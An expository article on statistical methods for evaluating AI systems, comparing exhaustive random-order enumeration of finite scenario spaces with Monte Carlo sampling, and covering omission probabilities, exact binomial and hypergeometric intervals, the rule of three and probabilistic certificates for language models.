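# Full enumeration versus random sampling in AI evaluation: when a test suite can give a certain verdict

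## Scenario spaces, failure rates and two ways of sampling

Testing software means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what it should have produced. AI evaluation works the same way. Anthropic's 2026 engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as an input to an AI system and grading logic for the output. There are usually far too many possible inputs to run, so evaluators run a selection and infer how the system would handle the rest. But some AI systems accept only a limited range of inputs, and evaluators can test those in two ways. Monte Carlo testing draws inputs independently at random, so the same one may come up twice, and estimates a failure rate from the results. Full enumeration runs every possible input once and shows whether the system ever fails.

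Both methods test a system on scenarios, each of which is one complete test input. What counts as complete depends on the system. *Anytime System Level Verification* (Mancini, Mari and colleagues, 2016) enumerates scenarios for simulated control systems, where a scenario is a finite sequence of disturbances, such as sensor faults, during a simulation. Its test cases had between 3.2 million and 35.6 million scenarios. For a language model that starts each session afresh, a scenario is a fully filled-in prompt. The scenario space is the set of all scenarios the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, and N is its size when it is finite.

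Consider an assistant on a public agency's website that answers questions about benefits. Users cannot type freely and must choose from five drop-down fields: the benefit (12 options), household type (9), employment status (5), residence status (4) and whether they already receive a payment (2). Software inserts the five choices into a fixed template and sends the result to a language model in a new session. The number of possible prompts, N, is 12 × 9 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 4,320. This assistant is invented, but its design is ordinary. Adding a sixth field with ten options would raise N to 43,200, and adding one free-text box would make it infeasible to list every prompt.

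### Failures, and who decides what counts as one

A failing scenario is one in which the system violates the stated requirement, and m is the number of failing scenarios in the space. For the benefits assistant, the requirement might be that each reply correctly states whether the person qualifies under the agency's rules.

A grader is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an output is a failure. Formal papers call it an oracle. Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and humans. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, list similar options for harmful text: a list of banned words, a trained classifier, or human moderators. A short program could grade the benefits assistant by extracting the yes or no from each reply and comparing it with the agency's eligibility table.

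Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the judgement about it, because a grader can miss real failures and flag acceptable replies. The true failure count m therefore depends on the assistant, while the count an evaluator records also depends on the grader. Suppose for now that the grader is always right and that each prompt gives the same result on every run, although language models do not guarantee this. Full enumeration then gives a certain pass or fail for the whole space, with no sampling error.

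### Does it ever fail, and how often?

There are two ways to turn failing scenarios into a single number. The failure fraction is m/N, with every scenario counting equally. The failure rate in use weights each scenario by how often it occurs in deployment:

failure rate in use = Σ P(x) · F(x), summed over all scenarios x,

where P(x) is the probability that the next request is x, and F(x) is 1 if x fails and 0 if it does not. Zhao takes this sum from the older study of software reliability. The weights P form what that field calls an operational profile, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define as a probability distribution over a system's inputs that reflects their relative frequency in actual operation.

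The failure fraction and the failure rate in use can differ widely. Suppose the assistant fails whenever a user combines one particular benefit with one particular household type. That combination covers 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 prompts, so the failure fraction is 40/4,320, or 0.9%. If the combination is housing support for single parents, it might make up 6% of requests, and the failure rate in use is then 6%. If it is a rare pension for a rare household type, it might make up one request in 10,000, and the rate is then 0.01%. In both cases m is 40, and the rates differ only because users make one request more often than the other.

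Zhao's own example comes from a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults in that study would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Zhao concludes that a bug count does not measure reliability. That is right, but an evaluator may need to know something other than reliability. An agency legally required to answer every claimant correctly, for example, may care as much about the rare pension as about housing support.

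An evaluator may therefore ask whether any of the 4,320 prompts fails, or how often the assistant fails, and the two questions require different evidence. One failing prompt is enough to answer the first question, but showing that no prompt fails requires testing the entire list, since the last prompt may still fail after 4,319 correct replies. Mancini and colleagues build this asymmetry into their method, which returns PASS only if no scenario in the space violates the requirement, and otherwise returns FAIL with a scenario that does. They note that a partial run can show that a design is faulty but not that it is correct.

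The question of how often needs no list at all. It needs scenarios that arrive in the proportions of real use, for instance a random sample of last month's requests, and a few hundred of those can support a useful estimate whether the space holds ten prompts or ten billion. What it cannot do without is knowledge of use. An evaluator who has run all 4,320 prompts and found 40 failures knows the failure fraction exactly and still cannot state the failure rate in use until someone supplies the weights. (If m is zero, the weights stop mattering, because the sum is zero for every user.)

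Zhao similarly distinguishes debug testing, which favours hard or suspicious cases to find faults, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already deployed and assesses whether the evidence supports a claim about remaining risk. Full enumeration does not fit neatly into either category, because it finds every failing scenario, the goal of debug testing, but its results also support a claim about use once an operational profile is available.

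The evaluator must also decide what the listed prompts represent. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The two need separate uncertainty calculations. Most benchmarks stand in for something larger, and evaluators usually want the second figure. In other cases, such as an audit of a fixed bank of test items, *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats the fixed set as the proper target. The fixed set is also the proper target for the benefits form, because no user can send a prompt from outside the list.

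*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) makes the same point about medical and scientific literature reviews, where researchers use language models to sort abstracts into relevant and irrelevant. A study that has the true and predicted label for every abstract in a review covers the whole population, so sampling error does not apply. Confidence intervals matter when researchers check only a random subset to decide whether to trust the model with the rest.

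### Drawing with and without replacement

Suppose the form has only ten prompts, one of which fails. The evaluator writes the numbers 1 to 10 on slips of paper, puts them in a hat and draws one to choose each test. After each test, the evaluator either puts the slip back or leaves it out.

If the evaluator returns each prompt to the pool after drawing it, they are sampling with replacement, which is how Monte Carlo testing works. Every draw has the same one-in-ten chance of hitting the failing prompt, so the probability that n draws all miss it is 0.9ⁿ. That is 35% after ten draws, 12% after twenty and about 1% after 44. It never reaches zero because draws can repeat earlier prompts. Ten draws reach only about 6.5 different prompts on average.

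If the slip stays out, the evaluator is sampling without replacement. The probability of having missed the failing prompt after n tests is 1 − n/10, which falls by 0.1 with each test and reaches zero after the tenth. In this one-failure case, it equals what verification engineers call the omission probability. The share of the space already run, n/N, is the coverage fraction.

Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000), in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, give the general formulas. With m failing inputs among N, the probability that n tests find at least one failure is

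with replacement: 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

without replacement: 1 − (N−m)/N × (N−m−1)/(N−1) × … × (N−m−n+1)/(N−n+1)

In the second formula, each clean test removes a harmless input from the pool, so failing inputs make up a growing share of what is left. Leung and colleagues give an example with ten inputs, five of which fail. Six distinct tests must include a failure because only five inputs are harmless. Six draws with replacement have a 1 in 64 chance of missing every failure, and more draws reduce that chance but never to zero.

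They also calculate how many draws with replacement it takes, on average, to reach a given number of distinct inputs. Covering a tenth of a large space takes about 5% more draws than distinct inputs, and covering half takes over 38% more. Reaching 999 inputs out of 1,000 takes about 6,900 draws. The choice between sampling with and without replacement therefore hardly matters at low coverage, but it matters much more as the evaluator nears full coverage. At low coverage, replacement also has advantages. Independent draws make the mathematics much simpler, nobody has to check for duplicates, and the evaluator can draw each prompt as often as real users send it.

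### Confidence intervals and two distributions

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 independent draws from the 4,320 prompts, with every prompt equally likely on each draw, and sees no failures. The best single estimate of the failure fraction is zero, but many small non-zero fractions would often produce the same result. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of values computed from the sample.

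The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method. In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934) defined the percentage as how often, over many samples, the true proportion lies between the two calculated limits. If a thousand evaluators each drew their own sample from the same space and computed their own interval, about 950 or more of the intervals would contain the true failure fraction, but no evaluator could tell from their own interval whether it was one of them.

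*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to errors in interpreting statistics, explains that the true value is either inside a computed 95% confidence interval or outside it, so it is wrong to say that the interval has a 95% chance of containing that value. Assigning a probability to a particular interval requires a further assumption about how plausible each failure rate was before the test.

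The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval applies this idea to independent draws. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of failures in n independent draws when every draw fails with the same probability p. If the evaluator sees x failures, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the value at which x or more would have that probability. For four defective items in a sample of 20, a NIST statistics handbook gives a 90% interval (with 5% on each side) of 7.1% to 40.0%, so 20 tests provide only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

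With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), a formula Nazeri and colleagues use for language models. For the 100 clean draws, the upper limit is 3.6%, which allows for up to 156 failing prompts in the benefits example. An evaluator who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the limit to just under 3%.

The word "exact" can mislead, because it refers to the use of the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation, as NIST explains in the manual for its Dataplot software. Because counts are whole numbers, the interval usually contains the true value somewhat more than 95% of the time, and never less. This makes exact intervals wider than approximate ones. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) measures the difference in length and how many extra tests it takes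 to shorten the exact intervals.

All of this assumes independent draws. When the evaluator sets each tested prompt aside, the count of failures follows the hypergeometric distribution instead. Take ten prompts of which three fail, and test five:

| Failures seen in five tests | With replacement (binomial) | Without replacement (hypergeometric) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 36.0% | 41.7% |
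| 2 | 30.9% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| 4 or 5 | 3.1% | 0% |

Both columns average 1.5 failures. The hypergeometric counts cluster more tightly around that average and can never exceed the three failures that exist, whereas a tester who draws with replacement can hit the same failing prompt twice. The variance of the hypergeometric count equals the binomial variance multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), which is close to 1 for a small sample from a large space and zero when n = N.

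Exact intervals also exist for this case. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, compute them for m, the number of special items in a population of known size. AI evaluators have begun to use the same hypergeometric distribution. One baseline in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) draws results without replacement from a grid of 4,400 recorded outcomes (880 coding tasks with five outputs each) and builds its interval from the exact distribution of the number of successes.

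For the benefits assistant, if 100 distinct prompts produce no failures, up to 154 prompts could still fail under the same 2.5% rule. If the 100 prompts are drawn with replacement, the limit is 156, a difference too small to change a decision. After 4,320 tests without a failure, the limit is zero for distinct prompts and three for draws with replacement.

Evaluators disagree about how to test a space like this one. Some would run all 4,320 prompts to get a certain verdict. Others would sample the space, arguing that the failure rate in use is what matters and that a modest number of draws can estimate it. A third group would use the structure of the space, since a well-chosen set of far fewer than 4,320 prompts could find the failures if they come from combinations of two or three field values.

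## The case for covering the whole space

Running every scenario in a finite space gives a certain verdict, but the run may take days, and a half-finished run seems to prove very little. A group at Sapienza University of Rome found a way to make an unfinished run informative. Their method runs every scenario exactly once, in random order, and at any moment gives an upper limit on the chance that such an order would have missed every failure so far. Mancini, Mari and colleagues (2014) presented the method with one test system in *Anytime System Level Verification via Random Exhaustive Hardware In The Loop Simulation*. They added a second system in the extended version, *Anytime System Level Verification via Parallel Random Exhaustive Hardware In the Loop* (2015), which a journal published in 2016.

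The group works on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical parts, such as an engine's fuel supply. Engineers mostly verify these systems in simulation, because tools that analyse the equations directly cannot handle systems of realistic size. Mancini and colleagues treat the simulated system as deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. They model anything that might vary, such as a failing sensor, as a disturbance at one of a series of fixed time steps, and they use a set of rules to define which sequences of disturbances can occur. In their introductory example, faults can occur only at whole seconds and at least five seconds apart. There are 64 ways to place faults in six seconds, but only eight obey the rule: no fault, a single fault at any of the six seconds, or two faults, one at the first second and one at the last.

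The grader in this setting is a monitor attached to the simulator. It outputs 0 while the system meets the requirement and switches permanently to 1 at the first violation. If even one scenario ends with a 1, it is a counterexample and the verdict is FAIL. However, Nazaria (2018), in *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, warns that coding mistakes in hand-written monitors can produce a false PASS or a false FAIL.

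The benefits assistant fits this scheme if its replies are repeatable. The five menu choices take the place of the disturbances, and the program that checks replies against the eligibility table takes the place of the monitor.

### Why the order has to be random

Mancini and colleagues argue that when an evaluator runs the tests in list order, the fraction covered measures the work done, not the assurance gained. They ask the reader to imagine an adversary who knows the order and decides where to put a single failing scenario. The adversary will put it last, so even after 4,319 of 4,320 tests have passed, the evaluator has no assurance against this adversary until the final test is run.

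The adversary represents the evaluator's ignorance of where the errors are, not a real person sabotaging the benefits form. Experts have usually tried the cases they could think of before anyone attempts full verification, so the remaining errors tend to be in cases nobody thought to try.

A milder version of the problem can arise without an adversary. A simple program would fill in the form one benefit at a time, in menu order, with 360 prompts for each. After 3,960 tests without a failure, the evaluator has covered 92% of the prompts but none about the twelfth benefit. Failures often share a field value, so testing in sorted order can leave them all until last. If the agency introduced the twelfth benefit last month, the assistant may well fail on those prompts.

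An evaluator who suspects the new benefit can test the prompts about it first, and will often find a fault sooner than by running all the prompts in random order. But if those prompts all pass, the result doesn't measure how confident the evaluator can be in the rest, because they weren't chosen at random. It is therefore sensible to run the suspicious prompts first and then the remaining ones in random order.

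Mancini, Mari and colleagues (2017) turn the adversary argument into a two-player game in *On Minimising the Maximum Expected Verification Time*. The verifier chooses an order, possibly at random, and the adversary chooses the failing scenario. The verifier tries to minimise the number of tests up to and including the failure, and the adversary tries to maximise it. If the verifier shuffles the list, the failing scenario is equally likely to be at any position, so the average is (N + 1)/2 tests whichever scenario the adversary picks. The adversary can guarantee the same average by picking the failing scenario at random, because then every order gives that average. Neither player can guarantee a better average, so shuffling is optimal. For the benefits assistant, the average is 2,160.5 tests, compared with a worst case of 4,320 for a fixed order.

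Shuffling is one of infinitely many optimal strategies in this game. Another is to toss a coin to choose between a list and its reverse. A scenario at position i in one is at position N + 1 − i in the other, so every scenario has the same average position. But the coin toss is much less useful to an evaluator who may have to stop early. A scenario at one end of the list has an even chance of coming last, so the chance of having missed it stays at 50% until the final test. With a full shuffle, that chance falls with every test.

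### The omission probability

Mancini and colleagues define the omission probability as the probability, over random orders, that every test so far has passed although a failing scenario remains. Suppose several computers share the work, each with its own shuffled slice of the list. If computer i has run nᵢ of its Nᵢ scenarios, their theorem is

omission probability ≤ 1 − (the smallest of the fractions nᵢ/Nᵢ)

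With a single slice, the omission probability is at most 1 − n/N. If no scenario fails, it is zero. If at least one fails, the shuffle is equally likely to put any given failing scenario at each of the N positions, so the chance that it lies beyond the first n is (N − n)/N, or 1 − n/N. Missing every failure requires missing that scenario, so the omission probability cannot be larger.

The proof uses no facts about the system, so the limit holds for any system, however it fails. The limit equals the true omission probability when one scenario fails and exceeds it when more do. After half the 4,320 prompts have passed, the limit is 50%, but the true probability is about 25% if two prompts fail and about 0.1% if ten fail.

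The theorem uses the smallest fraction because the failing scenario might be in the least complete slice. Suppose four computers are each assigned 1,080 of the benefits prompts and have run 1,080, 1,000, 900 and 540 of them. Together they have covered 81% of the space, but the limit is still 50%. An evaluator can avoid this by having all the computers draw from a single shuffled queue.

The omission probability measures how likely the shuffle is to leave every failing prompt untested, not how likely the system is to be faulty. Suppose 3,240 of the 4,320 prompts have passed, which puts the limit at 25%. The assistant either has a failing prompt or does not, so the randomness comes entirely from the shuffle. If it has exactly one, a quarter of all shuffles would have left that prompt untested.

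As with a confidence interval, turning the test result into a probability that the assistant is faulty requires an assumption about how likely a fault was before the test. Suppose there is either one failing prompt or none. After the same 3,240 clean results, an evaluator who began by giving the faulty case a 1% chance should now put it at about 0.25%, while one who began at 90% should still put it at 69%.

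The group's own wording can sometimes lead to the misreading. *Optimising Highly-Parallel Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mancini, Melatti and Tronci, 2023) describes a user who halts the run once the "residual probability of an error" drops below a threshold. The user can claim something closer to a significance level. After 95% coverage without a failure, the user can say that if any scenario fails, a random order had at least a 95% chance of exposing one by that point.

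### What it took to cover millions of scenarios

Mancini and colleagues tried the method on two models that come with Simulink, a widely used simulation package. The first models a cart that balances an upright pendulum while irregularities in the rail change the cart's effective weight. The pendulum must stay within 0.1 of vertical after the first two seconds. The second models a petrol engine's fuel controller with four sensors that can fail. A variable in the fuel and air model must never stay at zero for more than one second.

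Each system had a smaller and a larger disturbance model. For the pendulum they contained 3,208,276 and 35,641,501 scenarios, and for the fuel controller 4,023,955 and 12,948,712. The group prepared test runs for all four but simulated only the two smaller ones in full, because the larger ones would have taken too long. They used 16, 32 or 64 machines with eight processor cores each, giving 128 to 512 parallel processes. The total running times in hours were:

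| System and order of tests | 128 processes | 256 processes | 512 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, fixed order | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Pendulum, random order | 85.4 | 24.2 | 2.0 |
| Fuel controller, fixed order | 100.8 | 58.4 | 27.3 |
| Fuel controller, random order | 349.4 | 136.8 | 29.9 |

Random order was slow with 128 processes because it limited how much the simulator could reuse earlier work. When two scenarios begin with the same disturbances, the simulator can store its state at the point where they diverge and start the second from there. A sorted list puts such scenarios next to each other, so each process needs only a few stored states at once. Shuffling separates them, and each process could store at most 1,800 states, so it had to discard many that it needed again later. With 512 processes, each process's slice of the list was short enough for this to matter much less.

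A language model that answers each prompt in a new session has little comparable state to lose, so shuffling adds almost no work. Where order does affect the amount of work, an evaluator can instead start a sorted list at a random point and wrap round at the end. The proof still holds, with the same limit as for a shuffle, because it requires only that every scenario is equally likely to be at every position. However, failures that are close together in the list will usually take longer to find.

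In both full runs, the limit on the omission probability fell roughly linearly as coverage rose and stayed close to the untested share of the space. The theorem had already guaranteed that the limit was valid, and the experiments added evidence that hundreds of slices can advance at similar enough speeds to keep the limit tight. Random order also made the finishing time easier to predict. Once 30% of the scenarios had run, estimates were within 30% of the true time.

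Every scenario passed in both runs. This is the slowest possible outcome, because a failure would have ended the run early, so the times in the table are a fair guide to how long a PASS takes. Those times are for one attempt. As Mancini and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper, an engineer who fixes an error has to run the whole list again, since the fix may have introduced a new one. The agency also has to rerun the whole list whenever it changes the benefits assistant's template or model.

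The group has since prepared much larger spaces. The largest in the 2023 paper has 195,869,671 scenarios for the fuel controller. Running them all would have taken too long, so the group estimated the simulation time from a sample of simulator commands. Even with 65,536 parallel processes, they expected the full simulation to take 110 days, or 695 days without reusing stored states.

### What repeated draws cost

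Monte Carlo testing also becomes more informative as it runs, and it doesn't need a list of every case. But in a finite space it has no natural stopping point. Mancini and colleagues compare it to the coupon collector's problem, a standard puzzle about how many random coupons a collector must buy to get a complete set.

When k of the N prompts are still missing, each draw has a k/N chance of producing a new one, so the average wait for the next new prompt is N/k draws. Adding up the waits gives

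average draws to cover the space = N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

Drawing every one of 4,320 prompts at least once by random sampling with replacement takes about 38,700 draws on average, nine times the size of the list. The first half of the list takes an average of about 3,000 draws, the last ten prompts take about 12,700, and the last one alone takes 4,320. Even after 38,700 draws, there is a 43% chance that at least one prompt has never come up.

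That comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of Monte Carlo testing, because an evaluator looking for a failure does not have to draw every other prompt too. Suppose exactly one of the 4,320 prompts fails. Then 4,320 independent draws find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/4,320)^4,320, or 63%, while 4,320 distinct draws always find it. Reaching 95% takes about 12,940 independent draws or 4,104 distinct ones, a ratio of roughly three to one. Reaching 99% takes about 19,900 independent draws or 4,277 distinct ones. The ratio grows without limit as the target probability approaches 100%.

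If 40 prompts fail, the two methods are much closer. Using the detection formulas from Leung and colleagues, 100 independent draws have a 60.6% chance of hitting at least one of the 40:

1 − (1 − 40/4,320)^100 = 60.6%

With 100 distinct draws, the chance is

1 − (4,280/4,320) × (4,279/4,319) × … × (4,181/4,221) = 61.0%

Covering the space pays off when failures are very rare, or when the evaluator needs to rule them out completely.

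Leung and colleagues also asked whether distinct tests are better only because they waste no runs on duplicates. To find out, they gave the tester who draws with replacement extra draws as compensation. To get n distinct inputs on average from a space of N, that tester needs r draws, where

r = log(1 − n/N) / log(1 − 1/N)

Their main theorem is that n distinct tests are still at least as likely to find a failure as the compensated figure:

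detection probability of n distinct tests ≥ 1 − (1 − m/N)^r

The two sides are equal when exactly one input fails. With more failures, distinct tests usually have a further advantage, because failing inputs make up a growing share of the untested pool. In the earlier example of ten inputs, five of which fail, five distinct tests find a failure 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the compensated tester, who gets about 6.6 draws.

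This second advantage is tiny in larger spaces. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, the compensated figure was at least 99.98% of the probability for distinct tests. Nearly all the benefit of distinct tests therefore comes from avoiding duplicate runs, and Leung and colleagues advise testers to compare the effort of r − n extra runs with that of screening out duplicates. For prompts built from menus, screening takes almost no effort.

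Repeats matter more when the aim is to repair the system, because drawing one failing prompt several times can look like several failures. Leung and colleagues therefore propose counting distinct failures. If m of the N prompts fail, n independent draws find an average of m × [1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ] distinct failures. For example, if 40 benefits prompts fail, 4,320 independent draws find about 25 of them on average, while one pass through the list finds all 40.

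In the Rome group's 2017 paper, Mancini and colleagues say that drawing with replacement is worse in theory, but that the chance of drawing the same scenario twice is negligible in practice. That holds for a modest sample from a space of millions, but not for a sample of a few hundred or more from a space of 4,320.

### Shuffling a list without writing it out

All of this assumes that the evaluator has a list to shuffle. In the 2016 article, the group generated every scenario in advance and stored the results on disk. The largest set took seven and a half hours to generate and filled 107 gigabytes. For the benefits form, the evaluator only has to shuffle the numbers from 0 to 4,319, because a program can convert each number directly into the menu choices for one prompt. Each benefit accounts for 360 prompts, so dividing prompt number 2,717 by 360 gives 7, with 197 left over. The numbering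 starts at zero, so 7 is the eighth benefit. Dividing the remainder in the same way gives the fifth household type, the fifth employment status, the third residence status and the second payment option.

This becomes harder when one choice restricts another. Building each scenario step by step, choosing at random among the options still allowed, has two problems. The first is bias. In an example from the 2017 paper, the first step has two options, one with a single continuation and the other with two. Choosing evenly at each step draws the first scenario half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The worst-case average time to find a failure rises from 2 tests to about 2.17.

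The second problem is that a random walk can reach a dead end, where it has broken no rule but has no legal way to continue. Mancini, Melatti and Tronci (2021) studied this problem in *Any-horizon uniform random sampling and enumeration of constrained scenarios*, using a newer version of the fuel controller's rules. Only one sensor may be faulty at a time, and an optional extra rule requires a fault in the speed sensor between 9 and 11 time units after every fault in the throttle sensor. Suppose a random walk breaks the throttle sensor, repairs it, and then breaks the exhaust-oxygen sensor, which takes 10 to 15 units to recover. The speed sensor must now fail before the oxygen sensor has recovered, but two sensors can't be faulty at once, so the tester has to throw the walk away.

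The fuel controller study reports that up to 91% of random walks would be wasted this way under its most awkward combination of rules. The figure comes from counting sequences. As few as 9% of the sequences of a given length that had broken no rule so far could continue legally. A random walk does not reach every sequence with equal probability, so the actual share wasted could be higher or lower.

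Their remedy, a scenario generator, first removes the dead ends. It treats the rules as a machine that moves from state to state as events occur. A state is unsafe if every event leads either to a violation or to another unsafe state, and the program removes unsafe states until none remain. It then counts the legal continuations from each remaining state. Each state has one continuation of length zero. To count those of length k, the program takes each event allowed next, finds the number of continuations of length k − 1 from the resulting state, and adds these numbers together.

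The six-second example with eight legal fault patterns shows how the program can use these counts to find a scenario directly. In each pattern, 1 means a fault and 0 means no fault, and the patterns are numbered from 0 to 7 in dictionary order. The first six begin with 0 and the last two begin with 1. To find pattern 7, the program skips the first six by writing a 1 and subtracting 6, which leaves 1. The spacing rule forces the next four digits to be 0. One of the two remaining patterns ends in 0 and the other ends in 1. Counting from 0, the remaining 1 selects the second, so the program produces 100001 without constructing the other seven patterns.

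An evaluator can therefore shuffle the numbers from 0 to N − 1 and generate each scenario only when its turn comes. For the pendulum's 35.6 million scenarios, a shuffled list of numbers would take about 143 megabytes instead of 107 gigabytes. Building the generators in the 2021 study took between a tenth of a second and 14 minutes, and extracting one scenario typically took a small fraction of a second. Several computers can also share the work by dividing the range of numbers.

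The generator makes a large space easy to index, but someone still has to run the scenarios. Mancini and colleagues promise a certain answer only when the number of scenarios is "not-too-large" and there is time to simulate them all. In another of their case studies, the Apollo lunar module's autopilot, a single time step has 1,769,472 possible combinations of rotation commands and thruster faults, and simulating one sequence takes about 20 seconds. For a space like that, the generator's practical use is to supply a uniform random sample.

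## The case for Monte Carlo estimates

When a space is as large as the lunar module's, an evaluator can only sample it. Supporters of Monte Carlo testing would often sample a much smaller space too, because they want to know how often a system fails, and they can estimate that from a few hundred draws.

Suppose an evaluator makes 400 independent draws and 20 of them fail. The estimated failure rate is 5%. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

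√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 1.1 percentage points

A 95% interval therefore reaches about two points either side of the estimate. The size of the space, N, does not appear in the formula, so 400 draws give the same precision for the 4,320 benefits prompts, for the 43,200 prompts of the six-field version, and for a form with a free-text box whose prompts nobody could list. Drawing without replacement from a small space improves the precision somewhat. Coverage, however, does depend on N. After 400 distinct tests without a failure, the limit on the omission probability is 91% in the smaller space and 99% in the larger one, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing about whether a failure exists.

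Precision improves slowly, since halving the width of the interval takes four times as many draws. But an evaluator can choose the precision first and calculate how many draws it requires, without knowing anything about the space being sampled.

### Draws that follow real use

Testers can estimate the failure rate in use without a list of scenarios, by drawing cases in the proportions of real use, such as random entries from the agency's log of requests. Software engineers call this operational testing. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, tried it on DistilBERT, a small language model used to sort reviews into positive and negative. A person has to label each review before the model's answer can be graded, so they limited most comparisons to 200 tests. In a pool of 50,000 film reviews, where the model's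 true error rate was 11%, plain random samples of 200 contained about 22 errors on average. They also tried six more elaborate schemes, most of which use the model's own uncertainty to decide which reviews to test. One of these found about 79 errors in 200 tests but estimated the model's accuracy less well. Plain random sampling gave some of the most accurate estimates on that pool. This trade-off between finding errors and estimating accuracy matches Zhao's distinction between debug testing and acceptance testing.

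The agency can use a failure rate to estimate how many replies will be wrong. At 50,000 requests a month, a rate of 0.1% means about 50 wrong replies, and the agency can compare that with the error rate of its own staff or with the cost of handling appeals. A FAIL verdict with one counterexample doesn't give the agency enough information to make either comparison.

Sampling from real use can miss failures that affect people with unusual requests. If the assistant fails only on questions about the rare pension, which make up one request in 10,000, a sample of 300 requests has a 3% chance of including one. The evaluator will probably see no failures and correctly conclude that the failure rate is low, although 40 prompts give wrong answers every time. Sampling from last month's log will also miss requests about a benefit that the agency introduced this week.

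### The rule of three

Evaluators often see no failures at all, and a simple rule gives the upper limit in that case. If the failure rate is p, the probability that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The bound is therefore

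p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the whole 5% error probability on the upper side, unlike the two-sided limits given earlier for 100 clean draws. It gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1% after 300 clean draws and 0.1% after 3,000, while the exact calculation gives 0.994% and 0.0998%. If the evaluator drew the benefits prompts with equal probability, these limits allow for up to 42 failures among the 4,320 prompts after 300 clean draws, and up to four after 3,000. Making 3,000 draws takes more than two-thirds of the work of running the whole list. If the draws came from the log, the limits apply to the failure rate in use.

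The rule of three requires draws that are independent of one another and of the system's design. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use the exact binomial bound to limit how often a guardrail, here a language model that screens requests, lets an attack through. They test several candidate instructions for the guardrail on the same held-out attacks. With enough candidates, one is likely to look safe by luck, so they divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures rises from about 3/n to about 6/n.

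Their simpler procedure also fixes the candidates before anyone looks at the held-out results. The same caution applies to the benefits assistant. If its developers correct the template after seeing a failure, they need to test it on newly drawn prompts. Passing all of the same 300 prompts would no longer support a bound of 1%, because the developers fitted the template to those prompts.

### Certificates for language models

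In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce a programming language for this kind of test. They argue that some failures are inevitable in an immense input space, so a useful guarantee has to be about their probability. A Lumos program specifies a distribution of prompts and a condition that each response should meet. The software draws prompts independently, runs the model on each, grades the responses and computes a confidence interval, usually the exact binomial one, for the probability of an acceptable response. Chaudhary and colleagues call the result a certificate, though it holds with 95% confidence and not with certainty.

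One set of programs tests models that answer questions about driving scenes. The program samples the elements of a scene, such as a barrier ahead of the car or an empty road, and a simulator renders them as an image in either clear weather or heavy rain. The model then gets a question with a known answer. Each certificate uses 200 scenes. When the question was whether a right turn was possible, the correct answer was always yes. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, the interval for the probability of a correct answer was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

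Two hundred draws are plenty to show that rain matters here, since the intervals are far apart. It is less clear how dangerous the errors are. Chaudhary and colleagues call the result a critical safety risk, but in the failure they reproduce, the model advised against the turn because visibility was poor, which is wrong under the specification but over-cautious on the road.

A certificate also applies only to the distribution in the program. The model answered about 83% of the clear scenes and 6% of the rainy ones correctly. A program that mixed them equally would give about 45%, and one with rain in a tenth of the scenes would give about 75%. Lumos lets the programmer set the share of rainy scenes, but neither figure describes real driving unless someone has measured how often it rains on the roads in question.

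The software must also keep the draws independent. Chaudhary and colleagues require every outside tool to behave the same way throughout and carry nothing over between tests, so a language model acting as grader needs a fresh session each time. If these conditions hold, the size of the test space is hardly an obstacle. One of their medical programs draws questions from a graph with more than 100,000 nodes and four million connections, and they found that 99% of the running time was spent waiting for the tested model.

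### Choosing the questions adaptively

An evaluator who knows something about the questions can do better than drawing them with equal probability. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, treat a benchmark as a finite population and try to estimate a new model's accuracy on it from as few questions as possible. Their method, factorized active querying, uses earlier models' results on the same benchmark to represent each question as a short list of numbers. It represents the new model in the same way, and the two lists together give a predicted probability that the model will answer the question correctly.

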